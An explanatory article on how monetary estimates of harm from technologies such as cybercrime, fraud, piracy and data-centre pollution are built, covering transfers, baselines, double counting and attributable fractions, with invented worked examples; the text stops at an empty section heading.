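# How dollar estimates of technology harms are built and how reliable they are

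## What a total harm figure claims

An estimate of harm to society is a single money value for the damage an activity does, usually over one year and across a whole country or the world. Pollution is the traditional case in economics. Ministries, consultancies and security companies now publish similar estimates for cybercrime, fraud, disinformation and artificial intelligence, and officials quote them when arguing for new laws.

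The Carnegie Mellon economist Muller (2026) estimated in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that powering US data centres caused about $25 billion in pollution damage in 2025. In 2009, the security software company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in a year to data theft and cybercrime. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) later traced the origins of that figure for the news organisation ProPublica. *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019), for which the online security company CHEQ commissioned an economist, put the cost of fake news to the world economy at $78 billion a year. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027.

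These four figures are different kinds of quantity. Muller's is a modelled damage: he started from the electricity that some 2,800 facilities used, worked out the emissions, and put a dollar value on the resulting deaths and warming. McAfee's is an extrapolation that first appeared in a press release. Staff multiplied the average loss per surveyed company by the number of similar companies. CHEQ's is a sum of unlike items, including a slice of world stock-market value, bad retirement advice in the United States and the forecast size of the market for social media management tools. Deloitte's is a forecast based on risk scores and growth rates that its staff assigned to 26 types of fraud. The four figures have little in common except their currency, so comparing them doesn't show that cybercrime is forty times worse than data-centre pollution.

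### The arithmetic underneath

Most totals of this sort either have the following form already or can take it with a little rearranging:

**Total harm = the sum, over all categories, of (number of events × attributable share × loss per event)**

An event is whatever the estimator counts, such as a theft, an illness or a tonne of gas. The attributable share is the fraction of an observed loss that would not have happened without the cause in question.

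An invented town has a hire scheme for electric scooters. Its hospital treats 100 injured riders in a year, at $5,000 each in care and lost work. Without the scheme, 40 of them would have been injured riding bicycles instead, so the attributable share is 0.6 and the category comes to 100 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $300,000. Residents also report 400 damaged parked cars that year, at $1,000 a repair. They reported 200 a year before the scheme, so the attributable share is 0.5 and the category comes to 400 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $200,000. The scheme's total harm is $500,000.

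Official estimates follow the same pattern with more categories. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, a study for the UK Home Office, estimated a total of £14.4 billion for England and Wales: £5.0 billion spent in anticipation of fraud, £8.0 billion lost as a consequence of it and £1.4 billion spent in response. Some of the components are themselves calculated by multiplication. For the emotional harm to victims, they multiplied the likelihood of a condition such as anxiety by the loss in quality of life, its duration and the value of a year in full health, which the health ministry sets at £70,000 in 2022 prices. The total has no separate term for the attributable share because the study covers the cost of fraud itself, which makes the share 1. An estimate of what AI adds to fraud would need one, and the result would scale with it.

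Errors multiply within a category. If the town's statistician overstates each of the three injury inputs by 20 per cent, the injury estimate is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times its true value, or about $518,000. Across categories, errors add in dollars, so if the car damage estimate is correct, the total rises to about $718,000, which is 44 per cent too high. Opposite errors partly cancel. If one input is 20 per cent too high and another is 20 per cent too low, their product is only 4 per cent too low. An error in an input common to every category distorts the total more, because no correct category dilutes it.

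Both patterns appear in Muller's sensitivity analysis, which changes an estimate's inputs to see how far the result moves. When he raised the assumed load on data centres from 55 to 75 per cent of capacity, every part of the estimate rose in proportion, and the total went from $24.6 billion to $33.6 billion. When he instead priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50 rather than about $190, the greenhouse part shrank but the $4.6 billion for local air pollution did not change, and the total fell from $24.6 billion to $9.9 billion.

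Adding categories of harm is valid only if no loss is counted twice and the items are the same sort of thing. When the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released five studies of cyber attacks together, it warned readers in *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) not to add up the results, because the studies used different methods and covered different sectors and impacts.

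### Whose loss, and compared with what

The **social cost** of an activity is everything a society gives up because of it, whoever bears the loss. The **external cost** is the part that falls on other people and that those who cause it don't pay for. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the standard example of a factory owner who weighs the factory's costs and profits but ignores the neighbours' medical bills. In the scooter town, a rider's own broken wrist is part of the social cost but generally not the external cost, while the damage to parked cars is part of both. If the town made the hire company pay for the car repairs, the social cost would stay the same and the external cost would fall.

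Neither term means a loss of national income, although headlines often treat them that way. Fortune (2026) reported Muller's result as what data centres' environmental damage "cost the economy". About 80 per cent of that damage comes from greenhouse gases, which will harm people all over the world, many of them years from now. Very little of it reduced American output in 2025. Estimates also differ in whom they include in "society". The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, counts effects on UK residents, whereas Muller counted climate damage anywhere in the world.

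A **transfer** is money that moves from one person to another without being used up. The Green Book gives taxes, grants and fines as examples, and notes that the payer's cost equals the recipient's gain, so the payment alone leaves society no better or worse off. If the town fines reckless riders, the fines don't add to the harm. Cornwell and Watkins left banks' reimbursements to fraud victims out of their total on similar grounds. The sum a thief takes is also a transfer, because the money still exists even though the victim is poorer.

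An estimator measures a loss against a **counterfactual baseline**, which is the world without the harm or with less of it. The baseline for the scooter figures was a town with no scheme, where some riders would have cycled. If those riders would have walked instead, fewer of them would have been hurt without the scheme, so the attributable share would have been higher and the same hospital records would have produced a larger total. A government testing a proposal, by contrast, compares it with a world in which present arrangements continue, including the existing harm. The Green Book calls this "business as usual".

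The share of harm attributed to a technology also determines what a figure covers. Muller's $25 billion covers every kind of data centre, including cryptocurrency mines. Using an International Energy Agency estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the energy, he provisionally attributed $3.7 billion to AI. A headline that put the cost of AI's pollution at $25 billion would overstate his estimate by a factor of nearly seven.

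### Gross or net, total or marginal

Gross harm leaves out the benefits of an activity, and net harm subtracts them. If scooter riders save time worth $600,000, the town has a gross harm of $500,000 and a net gain of $100,000. The distinction matters most for technologies that nearly everyone uses. Anderson, Barton and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* that the cost of crime could rise as life moves online while society is still much better off, because the internet has made so much else cheaper. Muller found that if AI raised US gross domestic product by 0.5 per cent, his estimate of its pollution damage would equal 2.4 per cent of the gain. However, the people who breathe the extra particles may not be the ones who earn the extra income.

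"Gross" also has a narrower meaning. Muller calls his total "gross external damages" because he did not deduct what companies had already paid to cut pollution or buy emission permits. Readers of a "gross" figure therefore have to check what the estimator did not deduct.

Total harm is all the harm an activity causes, and marginal harm is the harm from one more unit of that activity. The two can differ enormously. Anderson and colleagues describe a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars. A government can learn almost nothing from that total about what another million dollars spent on filters would achieve. Anderson and colleagues therefore use a marginal test, under which public spending on defence is worth increasing as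 long as each extra dollar reduces losses by at least a dollar. On their numbers, spending on catching criminals met that test more easily than spending on antivirus software and firewalls.

Harm is measured if the events behind it have already happened and projected if they have not, though much measured harm is also calculated with a model. Nobody observed the deaths in Muller's estimate, but the data centres existed and drew power. He also calculated about $21 billion for facilities that were still only planned, and he advises caution with that number. Adding it to the 2025 figure gives about $45 billion, which is not the damage of any actual year.

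Scenario estimates are even further from measurement. One of the five UK studies summarised in techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy* estimated that a hypothetical cyber incident disrupting the rail network for a week would cost £1.8 billion. That amount cannot go into an annual total without a probability. If the chance of such an incident in a given year were one in fifty, a figure invented here for illustration, the expected annual loss would be £36 million.

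Estimates for single events and annual totals often appear side by side. *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites an estimated £1.9 billion loss from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and a £14.7 billion annual cost of cyber attacks to UK businesses. The annual figure comes from the DSIT collection, in which the average significant attack costs almost £195,000. Together, these figures imply about 75,000 such attacks a year. Jaguar Land Rover's loss equals nearly 10,000 average ones, so an annual total can change considerably depending on whether one attack of that size happened that year and was included in the data.

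### Which number each use requires

To set a tax, a government needs the marginal external cost. According to Helbling, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that polluters pay a tax equal to the harm they do to others. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of an open textbook, illustrates the calculation with banana growers who sell at $400 a ton. Without a tax, they produce 80,000 tons, and the last ton costs society $675 and the growers $400, an external cost of $275. If growers bore the full cost, they would stop at 38,000 tons, where the last ton costs society $400 and the growers $295. The right tax is the difference, $105, and a tax of $275 would cut production too far. Dividing total damage by total tonnage would give the average harm per ton, which is the wrong basis for the tax when harm per ton rises with output.

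Ranking problems by total harm requires totals that follow the same rules for what to count and how to price each kind of loss. Cornwell and Watkins used the framework that the Home Office uses to cost other crimes, so officials can compare fraud with burglary. The four figures at the start share no such framework. Even a sound ranking by size does not show where money would do the most good, because a huge problem may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

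Testing a proposed rule means comparing the harm it would prevent, relative to business as usual, with what it would cost. This requires the cost per event; the national total is nearly useless. The UK Home Office's *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (2026) describes its unit costs as designed mainly for policy decisions and value-for-money assessments. Cornwell and Watkins give £2,884 for each fraud against an individual. Of that, £274 is spending on prevention, which would continue even if one more fraud failed, so the avoidable part is closer to £2,610. A rule that costs £20 million a year would therefore break even if it stopped about 7,700 frauds a year, and an official can ask whether that many is plausible. The Green Book calls such a threshold a switching value, and calculating it does not require the £14.4 billion total.

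Winning attention requires the least of a total, which only has to be a single large number. A McAfee spokesman told Maass and Rajagopalan that the company had planned only to publish its survey results, and that staff built a model because so many people wanted a worldwide figure. More recently, EMARKETER's *Disinformation's $417 billion price tag* presents the consultancy Sopra Steria's estimate for 2024 as a number that should get the attention of every marketing chief who buys media. The largest part of that estimate, $227 billion, is consumer spending that fake reviews "influenced". Spending is not the same as loss, because a shopper who buys a kettle after reading a fake review still has a kettle. The harm is the difference between that kettle and the one an honest review would have led to, plus whatever honest sellers and wary buyers lose, and the purchase price doesn't measure any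 of this.

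## Deciding which losses count, and counting each once

Suppose a retired teacher sends $10,000 to a fake investment site. She then spends 30 hours on the phone to her bank and the police, which is worth $600 at $20 an hour. The bank spends $400 on an investigation and recovers nothing. She buys $200 of security software. Because she no longer trusts online banking, she also spends 15 extra hours at her local branch over the next year, worth $300. The scammer keeps the $10,000, which he got using time and equipment that would have produced $4,000 in honest work. The amounts are illustrative, but the items are typical.

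| Item | Victim | Country, scammer at home | Country, scammer abroad | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money the victim sends | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money the scammer receives | – | −$10,000 | – | −$10,000 |
| Scammer's time and equipment | – | $4,000 | – | $4,000 |
| Victim's lost hours | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Bank's investigation | – | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Later security spending | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
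| Lost trust | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$11,100** | **$5,500** | **$11,500** | **$5,500** |

The teacher is $11,100 worse off. If the scammer lives in her country, the country is only $5,500 worse off, because the $10,000 he stole went from one resident to another. If he lives abroad, that money leaves the country, which loses $11,500. His own country gains $6,000, the stolen money minus the value of the honest work he gave up, so the world still loses $5,500. National totals for cross-border crime therefore don't add up to a world total unless someone subtracts what the criminals' countries gained.

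The smaller rows are harder to fill in than they look. In their 2012 study of cybercrime, Anderson and colleagues cite a US support centre for identity theft whose clients reported spending more than 300 hours repairing the damage in 2004 and 68 hours in 2009. At $20 an hour, that is more than $6,000 or $1,360 for the same row. Lost trust is even harder to estimate. In a 2010 survey, 14 per cent of UK consumers said security worries had kept them from buying something online, but most of them bought the goods in a shop instead. Anderson and colleagues therefore left out the value of the missed online purchases and counted only the extra trouble of searching offline, which they put at perhaps $700 million a year.

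### Why economists subtract the thief's gain

Because stolen money is a transfer, the thief's gain offsets the victim's loss in a national total. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, wrote the net damage from crime as

**D(O) = H(O) − G(O)**

where O is the number of offences, H the harm to everyone else and G the gain to offenders. For the scam with both parties in one country, H is $11,500, G is $6,000 and D is $5,500. A theft that takes no effort and frightens nobody, such as pocketing a banknote that a stranger has dropped, would have a net damage of about zero.

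Most people find that conclusion hard to accept, and economists have an answer that doesn't depend on moral disapproval. It goes back to *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) by Gordon Tullock, who was puzzled that studies kept finding very small costs for practices economists deplored. The chance to take other people's wealth draws labour and equipment into stealing, and the threat of theft draws more into guarding. Whatever those resources would otherwise have produced is lost, and nobody's gain offsets it. The legal scholar Richard Posner, in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), credits Tullock and Becker with this point and adds that a thief may also break things or value the goods less than their owner did.

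Becker extended this argument in a footnote that justifies much of what crime statisticians do. If scamming pays $6,000 more than honest work and anyone can take it up, more people will, until the extra gain disappears. Criminals as a group then bear about $10,000 in effort, failed attempts and prison risk for every $10,000 they take. The scammer's row in the table rises from $4,000 to $10,000, and the world total from $5,500 to $11,500. The sum stolen is then a fair approximation of the resources thieves use up, even though the theft itself is a transfer.

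The approximation depends on free entry, and a gang with rare skills or a friendly police force can keep much of its takings as pure gain. Leaked accounts from illicit online pharmacies, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, show operators with a net income of 10 to 20 per cent of sales after paying advertisers, suppliers and card processors. That fits Becker's argument fairly well, although some of those advertisers were criminals too and may have made pure gains of their own. The pharmacies also shipped real pills, and a scammer who ships nothing presumably has lower costs.

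A simpler argument for counting victims' losses in full is that the teacher didn't agree to the transfer, and by outlawing fraud, a government has arguably already decided to give no weight to the scammer's enjoyment of her money. On this view, the scam costs $11,500 wherever he lives. An estimator who takes this view should also leave out the scammer's $4,000 of effort, because he recovers it from the stolen $10,000. Adding it would bring the total to $15,500 and count the $4,000 twice.

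Published estimates differ on whether to subtract what criminals gain from what victims lose. David Anderson's *The Cost of Crime* estimates the annual burden of all US crime, excluding transfers from victims to criminals but including private precautions, fear and lost time. Ross Anderson's cybercrime team didn't subtract what criminals earned. Either choice is defensible, but the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because they can differ even when the amount of crime is the same.

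### The cybercrime framework and its results

The UK Ministry of Defence asked for the 2012 study after many experts disbelieved an earlier government-backed estimate. Anderson and colleagues divided the cost to society into three parts:

- **Direct losses** are what a victim suffers from a particular crime, such as stolen money and the hours spent resetting accounts.
- **Indirect losses** are what society bears because a type of crime exists, whether or not a given attempt succeeds. Reduced use of online banking is an example.
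- **Defence costs** are spending on prevention, detection and policing, along with the inconvenience it causes, such as an important message that ends up in a spam folder.

They recorded criminals' revenue separately and did not add it to the total. In this scheme, the teacher's money and hours are $10,600 of direct losses, her extra trips to the branch are $300 of indirect losses, and the bank's investigation and the software are $600 of defence costs, for a total of $11,500. In practice nobody could trace the $300 to one scam, so the team estimated indirect losses for whole populations.

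They also sorted crimes by how much the internet had changed them. Traditional crimes, such as tax and welfare fraud, are old offences that people now commit through online forms. Transitional crimes, such as payment card fraud, existed before but work very differently online. New crimes, such as fake antivirus software, could not exist without the internet. Botnets and other shared criminal infrastructure had their own category, because the cost of cleaning infected computers would otherwise be counted under every crime that uses this infrastructure.

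Traditional frauds cost a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars per citizen per year. Common new scams earned criminals only tens of pence or cents per citizen per year, but the indirect and defence costs of new crimes were at least ten times what the criminals made. The paper puts transitional frauds at a few pounds per citizen per year in its summary and a few tens of pounds in its conclusion, a tenfold discrepancy within one careful study. The team claimed to be reasonably sure only of the orders of magnitude.

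*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise and found much the same pattern. Traditional offences cost low hundreds of dollars per person, payment fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars, and new crimes cost tens of cents. Defending against the platforms behind payment fraud and the new crimes cost each citizen tens of dollars. *Plus Ça Change* (2019), a talk by team member Richard Clayton, put the original study's figure for defence at about $100 a person, so even members of the team round these numbers differently. Payment fraud more than doubled in value over the seven years but fell slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more by card and online.

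The 2012 paper has a long table of estimates but no total. Anderson and colleagues thought any total would be misleading, because people would quote it without the caveats. The rows for new crimes in the UK sum to roughly $165 million. Adding payment fraud, telephone fraud and the cost of criminal infrastructure brings the sum to about $4.5 billion, half of which comes from two rough guesses about lost confidence, one for consumers and one for merchants. Including tax and welfare fraud raises it to about $18.4 billion. The total can thus vary more than a hundredfold depending only on which offences count as cybercrime.

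### Detica's £27 billion

The estimate that had prompted the Ministry's request, *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, does give a grand total, putting the annual cost to the UK at £27 billion. The security company Detica published it with the Cabinet Office in February 2011. Businesses bore about £21 billion of the cost, citizens £3.1 billion and the government £2.2 billion. Intellectual property theft, meaning stolen designs and trade secrets, accounted for £9.2 billion, about a third of the total, though people often describe it as most of the total. Industrial espionage, such as spying on a rival's bid for a contract, added £7.6 billion, bringing the combined share to 62 per cent.

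Detica's staff estimated intellectual property losses sector by sector by multiplying five numbers: the value the sector adds, the fraction of it that comes from intellectual property, the proportion that criminals steal, how far a thief could exploit it, and how much revenue the owner would then lose. In an invented example, a sector adds £20 billion, a quarter of it from intellectual property. If 10 per cent of that is stolen, half of the stolen part is exploitable and the revenue loss is 40 per cent, the estimated loss is £100 million. Doubling the stolen proportion to 20 per cent would double the estimate to £200 million.

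The estimate therefore depends on the stolen proportion, which Detica acknowledged "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence". Detica instead assumed that theft rises with criminals' motivation, which it judged from factors such as the size of the market and the importance of getting a product out quickly. It then assigned each sector a best, worst and most likely probability. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011), posted on the Cambridge security research blog the day the estimate was released, pointed out that Detica had not published these probabilities or explained where they came from. Without them, nobody can reproduce the calculation, and the range from best to worst doesn't help because both ends rest on the same undisclosed judgements.

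In Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*, Detica's technical director, Henry Harrison, defended the work as a first effort and argued that there was no use in announcing an economic problem without a number. The company had also described its results as an illustrative guide, not as accurate estimates. That description was reasonable, but the government's press release, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), began by stating that the overall cost "is £27 billion per year". Better data have not since supported the estimate, and in 2019 Clayton still found no compelling evidence on the level of losses from industrial espionage.

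Even with perfect data, some of the £27 billion would be transfers. When someone copies a design, the owner keeps the design but loses business to the copier. If the copier is another British company, most of that business stays in the country. The same applies to a stolen bid. For mergers, Detica estimated how much criminals could make by trading shares undetected on inside information. It put mining's espionage losses at £1.6 billion, partly because the industry was going through so many mergers. But a criminal who buys shares ahead of a takeover profits at the expense of the shareholders who sold to him. The mining company loses nothing on that trade, and Britain loses only if the seller is British and the buyer is not.

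### Four ways to enter a loss twice

Double counting usually happens because one loss has several names, each from a different data source. Detica's list of the effects of stolen secrets includes lower turnover, lower profitability and a lower share price. Detica did not price these separately, but anyone who did and added the results would count the same lost sales three times.

**Revenue and profit.** Suppose a shop closes for a week after a cyber attack and loses $1 million in sales, but saves $700,000 on stock it doesn't have to buy. It is $300,000 worse off. Adding the lost sales to the lost profit would give $1.3 million. The test for double counting is whether one item can be calculated from the other. Profit is revenue minus costs, so the total should include only the lost profit. The national loss is smaller still if customers went to another shop, because that shop's extra profit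 offsets the loss.

**A company's loss and its share-price fall.** A share price is what investors will pay for a share of a company's future profits. If they expect the attack to cost the company $300,000, its market value should fall by about $300,000. If the share price would recover once someone reimbursed the company for everything it lost, the fall and the company's loss are the same loss. Sometimes the market value falls by more, say $500,000, because investors also expect customers to leave later. An estimator can then use the $500,000 instead of the $300,000, but adding them to get $800,000 would count the $300,000 twice.

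An estimate can count deaths twice if the price it puts on an illness already includes the risk of dying from it. Suppose pollution makes 100 people ill and 10 of them die. Treatment and suffering cost $50,000 a case, and each death is valued at $10 million using the value of a statistical life (what people together would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided). The total is $5 million for illness plus $100 million for deaths. Some studies instead include the risk of dying in the price of a case, which here would be $1.05 million, or $105 million for all 100 cases. Adding the deaths again would bring the total to $205 million. Deaths should be added separately only if the price of the illness assumes that the patient survives. Adding lost earnings to the value of a death can also double count, because people who pay to reduce their risk of death are partly paying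 to protect their future income.

The cost of fraud includes spending on prevention but not the losses prevented. If a bank spends $1 million on fraud detection that stops $5 million of fraud, and criminals still steal $3 million from its customers, fraud has cost $4 million, counting customers' losses in full. A security vendor might add the prevented $5 million and report $9 million, but nobody lost that $5 million. Prevented losses belong in the calculation of whether the detection system was worth buying. Insurance can also lead to double counting. Premiums pay for claims, so a total that includes both premiums and insured losses counts the same money twice, except for the part of the premiums that covers the insurer's running costs.

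### Harms that enter as zero

An estimate can pass all four tests and still be far too low, because it leaves out harms that have no price. Becker noticed this in the US government's crime figures for 1965, which measured the cost of murder by the victims' lost earnings. By that method, the murder of a retired person with no earnings costs nothing. He thought the total of about $15 billion for the direct costs of crime might be a significant understatement, partly because it left out the value society places on life.

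Distress is the most common omission. Anderson and colleagues list it among direct losses but generally disregard it, because it is hard to measure and victims can't usually sue for it. The effect of leaving it out depends on the crime. They quote Home Office figures for an average robbery in which the robber takes £109, while health services cost £483, lost output £1,011 and distress £3,048. Distress makes up about two-thirds of the sum of those four items, and the stolen property about 2 per cent.

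The table for the $10,000 scam has the same gap, because it has no row for the teacher's distress. Suppose anxiety and shame reduce her quality of life by a tenth for six months, and that a year in full health is worth $90,000. The loss is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $90,000 = $4,500. Nobody else gains what she loses, so the amount belongs in every column and raises the world total from $5,500 to $10,000. The inputs are guesses, but leaving the row out amounts to a guess of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. If no defensible price exists, the estimator can report the harm in its own units beside the total, such as the number of people who needed treatment for anxiety.

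Overcounting in one part of an estimate and omissions in another don't reliably cancel. Detica's £27 billion estimate included billions of pounds for secrets whose theft nobody had measured, and its espionage figure is probably much too high. But it left out antivirus software and other precautions, which Anderson's team found to be among the largest costs of new cybercrime. It also excluded cyberbullying and the online grooming of children because the offenders weren't after money.

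## Choosing what the world is compared with

After deciding which losses to count, an estimator has to choose a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the technology. Suppose 30 per cent of the 100,000 people in a city heat their homes with a new gas heater that doubles the risk of a lung disease. Everyone else has a risk of 1 per cent a year, so each year 700 people without the heater and 600 with it fall ill, 1,300 in all. The number of those cases attributed to the heaters depends on the baseline.

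| Baseline | Cases in that world | Cases due to the heaters | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heaters at all | 1,000 | 300 | How much disease comes with this technology? |
| The coal stoves they replaced, which multiply the risk by 2.5 | 1,450 | −150 | Did the switch make people healthier? |
| The same heaters with a flue that halves the extra risk | 1,150 | 150 | What would a rule requiring flues achieve? |
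| Last year, when 25 per cent of people had a heater | 1,250 | 50 | Is the problem growing? |

At $10,000 a case, the heaters do $3 million, $1.5 million or $0.5 million of harm, or save $1.5 million, depending on what they are compared with. Each figure is correct for its own comparison but misleading when used to answer a different question. A campaigner who quotes $3 million in support of the flue rule promises twice what the rule can deliver. The saving is relative to coal stoves, so it gives a manufacturer no argument against flues.

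A world without the technology is the easiest baseline to calculate, but it is also the hardest to imagine, because people without heaters would be cold or would burn something else. Headlines often use last year's level, but that level already includes some harm, and better record-keeping can make harm appear to grow. The same choice arises when deciding whether to assign a data centre's electricity the grid's average emissions or those of the power stations that run because of the extra demand.

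### The theoretical minimum

The most carefully defined baseline comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much death and illness each disease and risk factor causes. Its researchers compare people's actual exposure to a risk with a theoretical minimum, the pattern of exposure that would give the population the lowest possible risk. In *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, which used this method, the minimum is zero for most risks, including smoking, but not for cholesterol or body mass index, because nobody could live with either at zero. For outdoor air pollution, researchers used the natural background level of particles, according to *Knowns and unknowns on burden of disease due to chemicals*.

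Using one rule for every risk makes the results comparable. The 2023 edition, which *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland* applies to Polish provinces, covers 88 risk factors this way. But the minimum may not be attainable, so the estimated burden of air pollution can be larger than the saving from a clean-air law. *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene* uses a baseline closer to policy, matched as far as possible to the United Nations development goals.

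The study's 2015 edition, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment of 79 behavioural, environmental and occupational, and metabolic risks*, distinguishes attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the illness people would not have today if their past exposure had been different. Avoidable burden is the future illness that a change in exposure now could prevent. A lifelong smoker's lung cancer is part of the attributable burden, but a ban passed this year can't reverse it.

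### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists usually calculate the attributable share with a formula called the **population attributable fraction**:

**AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

Here p is the proportion of people exposed and RR, the relative risk, is their risk divided by that of unexposed people. With p = 0.3 and RR = 2, the fraction is 0.3 / 1.3, or 23 per cent, which matches the 300 of 1,300 cases that the heaters caused. If the risk without a heater is 1, the average risk across the city is 1.3, and the extra 0.3 is due to the heaters. The same reasoning works for other baselines, such as a city where the heaters have flues. Flues would bring the average risk down to 1.15, so they would prevent (1.3 − 1.15) / 1.3 = 11.5 per cent of cases.

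The formula is valid only if the heaters cause the extra risk. If heater owners tend to be older, some of that risk is due to age, and the estimator has to correct the relative risk for age before using it.

### Shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

Suppose 100 frauds each cost their victims $1,000. In 60 of them, the fraudster needed both a leaked customer database and a cloned voice, and would have failed if either had been missing. In 20, the fraudster needed only the leaked data, in 10 only the cloned voice, and in 10 neither.

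Suppose 100 frauds cost their victims $1,000 each, and some depended on leaked data, cloned voices or both. A campaign for data protection can truthfully attribute $80,000 of the losses to leaks, because 80 of the frauds would have failed without them. A campaign against voice cloning can truthfully attribute $70,000 to cloned voices, because 70 would have failed without those. Neither campaign counts any fraud twice in its own total, but 60 frauds depended on both causes and appear in both totals. Adding the totals therefore gives $150,000, although the victims lost only $100,000 and removing both causes would have saved $90,000.

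Most illnesses have several causes, so epidemiologists meet this problem constantly. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease that results from a combination of smoking, inactivity and a poor diet, and that researchers therefore attribute to all three. Because these cases are counted more than once, subtracting the known shares from 100 per cent doesn't give the unexplained share of a disease. One remedy is to report each combination of causes separately, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* develops a way to do this when only summary statistics are available. For the frauds, the groups would be 20, 10, 60 and 10, which add up to 100. This still doesn't settle which campaign should get the 60, and it is hard to see how any calculation could.

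The formula can also make exposures appear to overlap when they do not. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which nobody has both exposures. One doubles the risk for 20 per cent of people and the other triples it for 30 per cent. Applied to each exposure in turn, the formula gives 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, a total of 54.2 per cent, but together the exposures account for only about 44 per cent. Counting cases suggests a simpler explanation than the paper's, which treats the discrepancy as a general property of attributable fractions. Among 1,000 people with a basic risk of 1 per cent, 18 fall ill, 2 of them because of the first exposure and 6 because of the second. These are 11 and 33 per cent of the cases, which add up to the correct 44 per cent. The formula overstates both shares because its denominator leaves out the cases that the other exposure caused.

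### Illegal copies and lost sales

Someone who downloads an album illegally costs the record company a sale only if he would otherwise have bought it. Industry groups have often assumed that he would. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, put US losses from software piracy at $9 billion in 2008 by assuming that each pirated copy displaced one legitimate sale.

Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine estimates of the losses from counterfeiting and piracy. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010) lists three conditions for counting a fake as a full lost sale: the fake is almost as good as the original, the buyer pays full price, and the buyer doesn't know it is fake. Counterfeit medicine sold through an ordinary pharmacy may meet all three, but a free download usually meets only the first.

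Economists who measured the effect of copying found that it displaced far less than one sale per copy. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American university students in 2003 and 2004 and found that five downloads displaced about one purchase. Downloading cut spending by $25 per student but gave each student music they valued at an extra $70. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf compared each album's weekly downloads with its sales over 17 weeks in 2002 and found no effect. If every download replaces a sale, as the industry assumes, 1,000 downloads of a $10 album cause a loss of $10,000. The loss is $2,000 at Rob and Waldfogel's rate and zero at Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's. None of these rates is safe to apply everywhere. Students are not typical buyers, and the 17-week study could not detect sales lost in later weeks.

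Pricing each copy also requires an assumption about what buyers would otherwise have done. When US customs officers seized 252,968 DVDs with counterfeit trademarks, the agency valued them at $204,904 on the domestic market and more than $7.1 million at the recommended retail price. The higher figure makes sense only if the buyers would have paid the retail price. For one shipment of fake sunglasses, the retail valuation was about 650 times the domestic one.

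GAO also tried to trace three widely quoted official figures to their sources, and failed each time:

- A 2002 press release from the FBI put the annual loss to US businesses from counterfeiting at $200–250 billion. FBI officials had no record of the data or the method.
- Customs and Border Protection had announced losses of $200 billion a year and 750,000 jobs, also in 2002. An official told GAO that the figures were of uncertain origin and had been discredited. An internal memo told staff in March 2009 to stop using them, but another part of the same department carried on.
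- A car parts association attributed an estimate of $3 billion in lost sales to the Federal Trade Commission, whose officials could neither find it nor remember producing it.

A fourth figure, that fakes make up 5 to 7 per cent of world trade, was no better supported. In 2004, New York City's comptroller nevertheless applied a 6 per cent share to world trade of $7.6 trillion and estimated the trade in fakes at $456 billion. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated the share at 1.95 per cent for 2007.

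GAO thought piracy was a sizeable problem, and most of the evidence it reviewed suggested that the bad effects outweighed the good, but it found no way to calculate the net effect on the economy. Part of the difficulty is that people who don't pay for a film spend the money on something else. A study for the Institute for Policy Innovation, a think tank, estimated that piracy reduced US output by $58 billion. It took the industries' own loss figures and applied multipliers, which estimate how a fall in one industry's sales spreads to its suppliers, but it left out the businesses where consumers spent the money they had saved.

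### Old crimes on new channels

Crime can also move online without increasing overall. Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds a year by post and telephone and 200 online. Ten years later it has 400 by post and telephone and 800 online. Online fraud has quadrupled, but the total is still 1,200. A report on "the cost of online fraud" would show a steep rise, even though all its numbers could be accurate.

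Anderson's team concluded in 2019 that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was now online. That proportion alone can't show how much crime the internet has added, because it would also rise if burglars switched to phishing. Even if total property crime stayed flat, online crime might not simply have replaced offline crime. Better locks might have reduced burglary anyway, in which case the online crimes are additional. Estimating the increase requires victim surveys that cover both kinds of crime over many years, and an explanation of why offline crime fell.

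### When experts supply the cause

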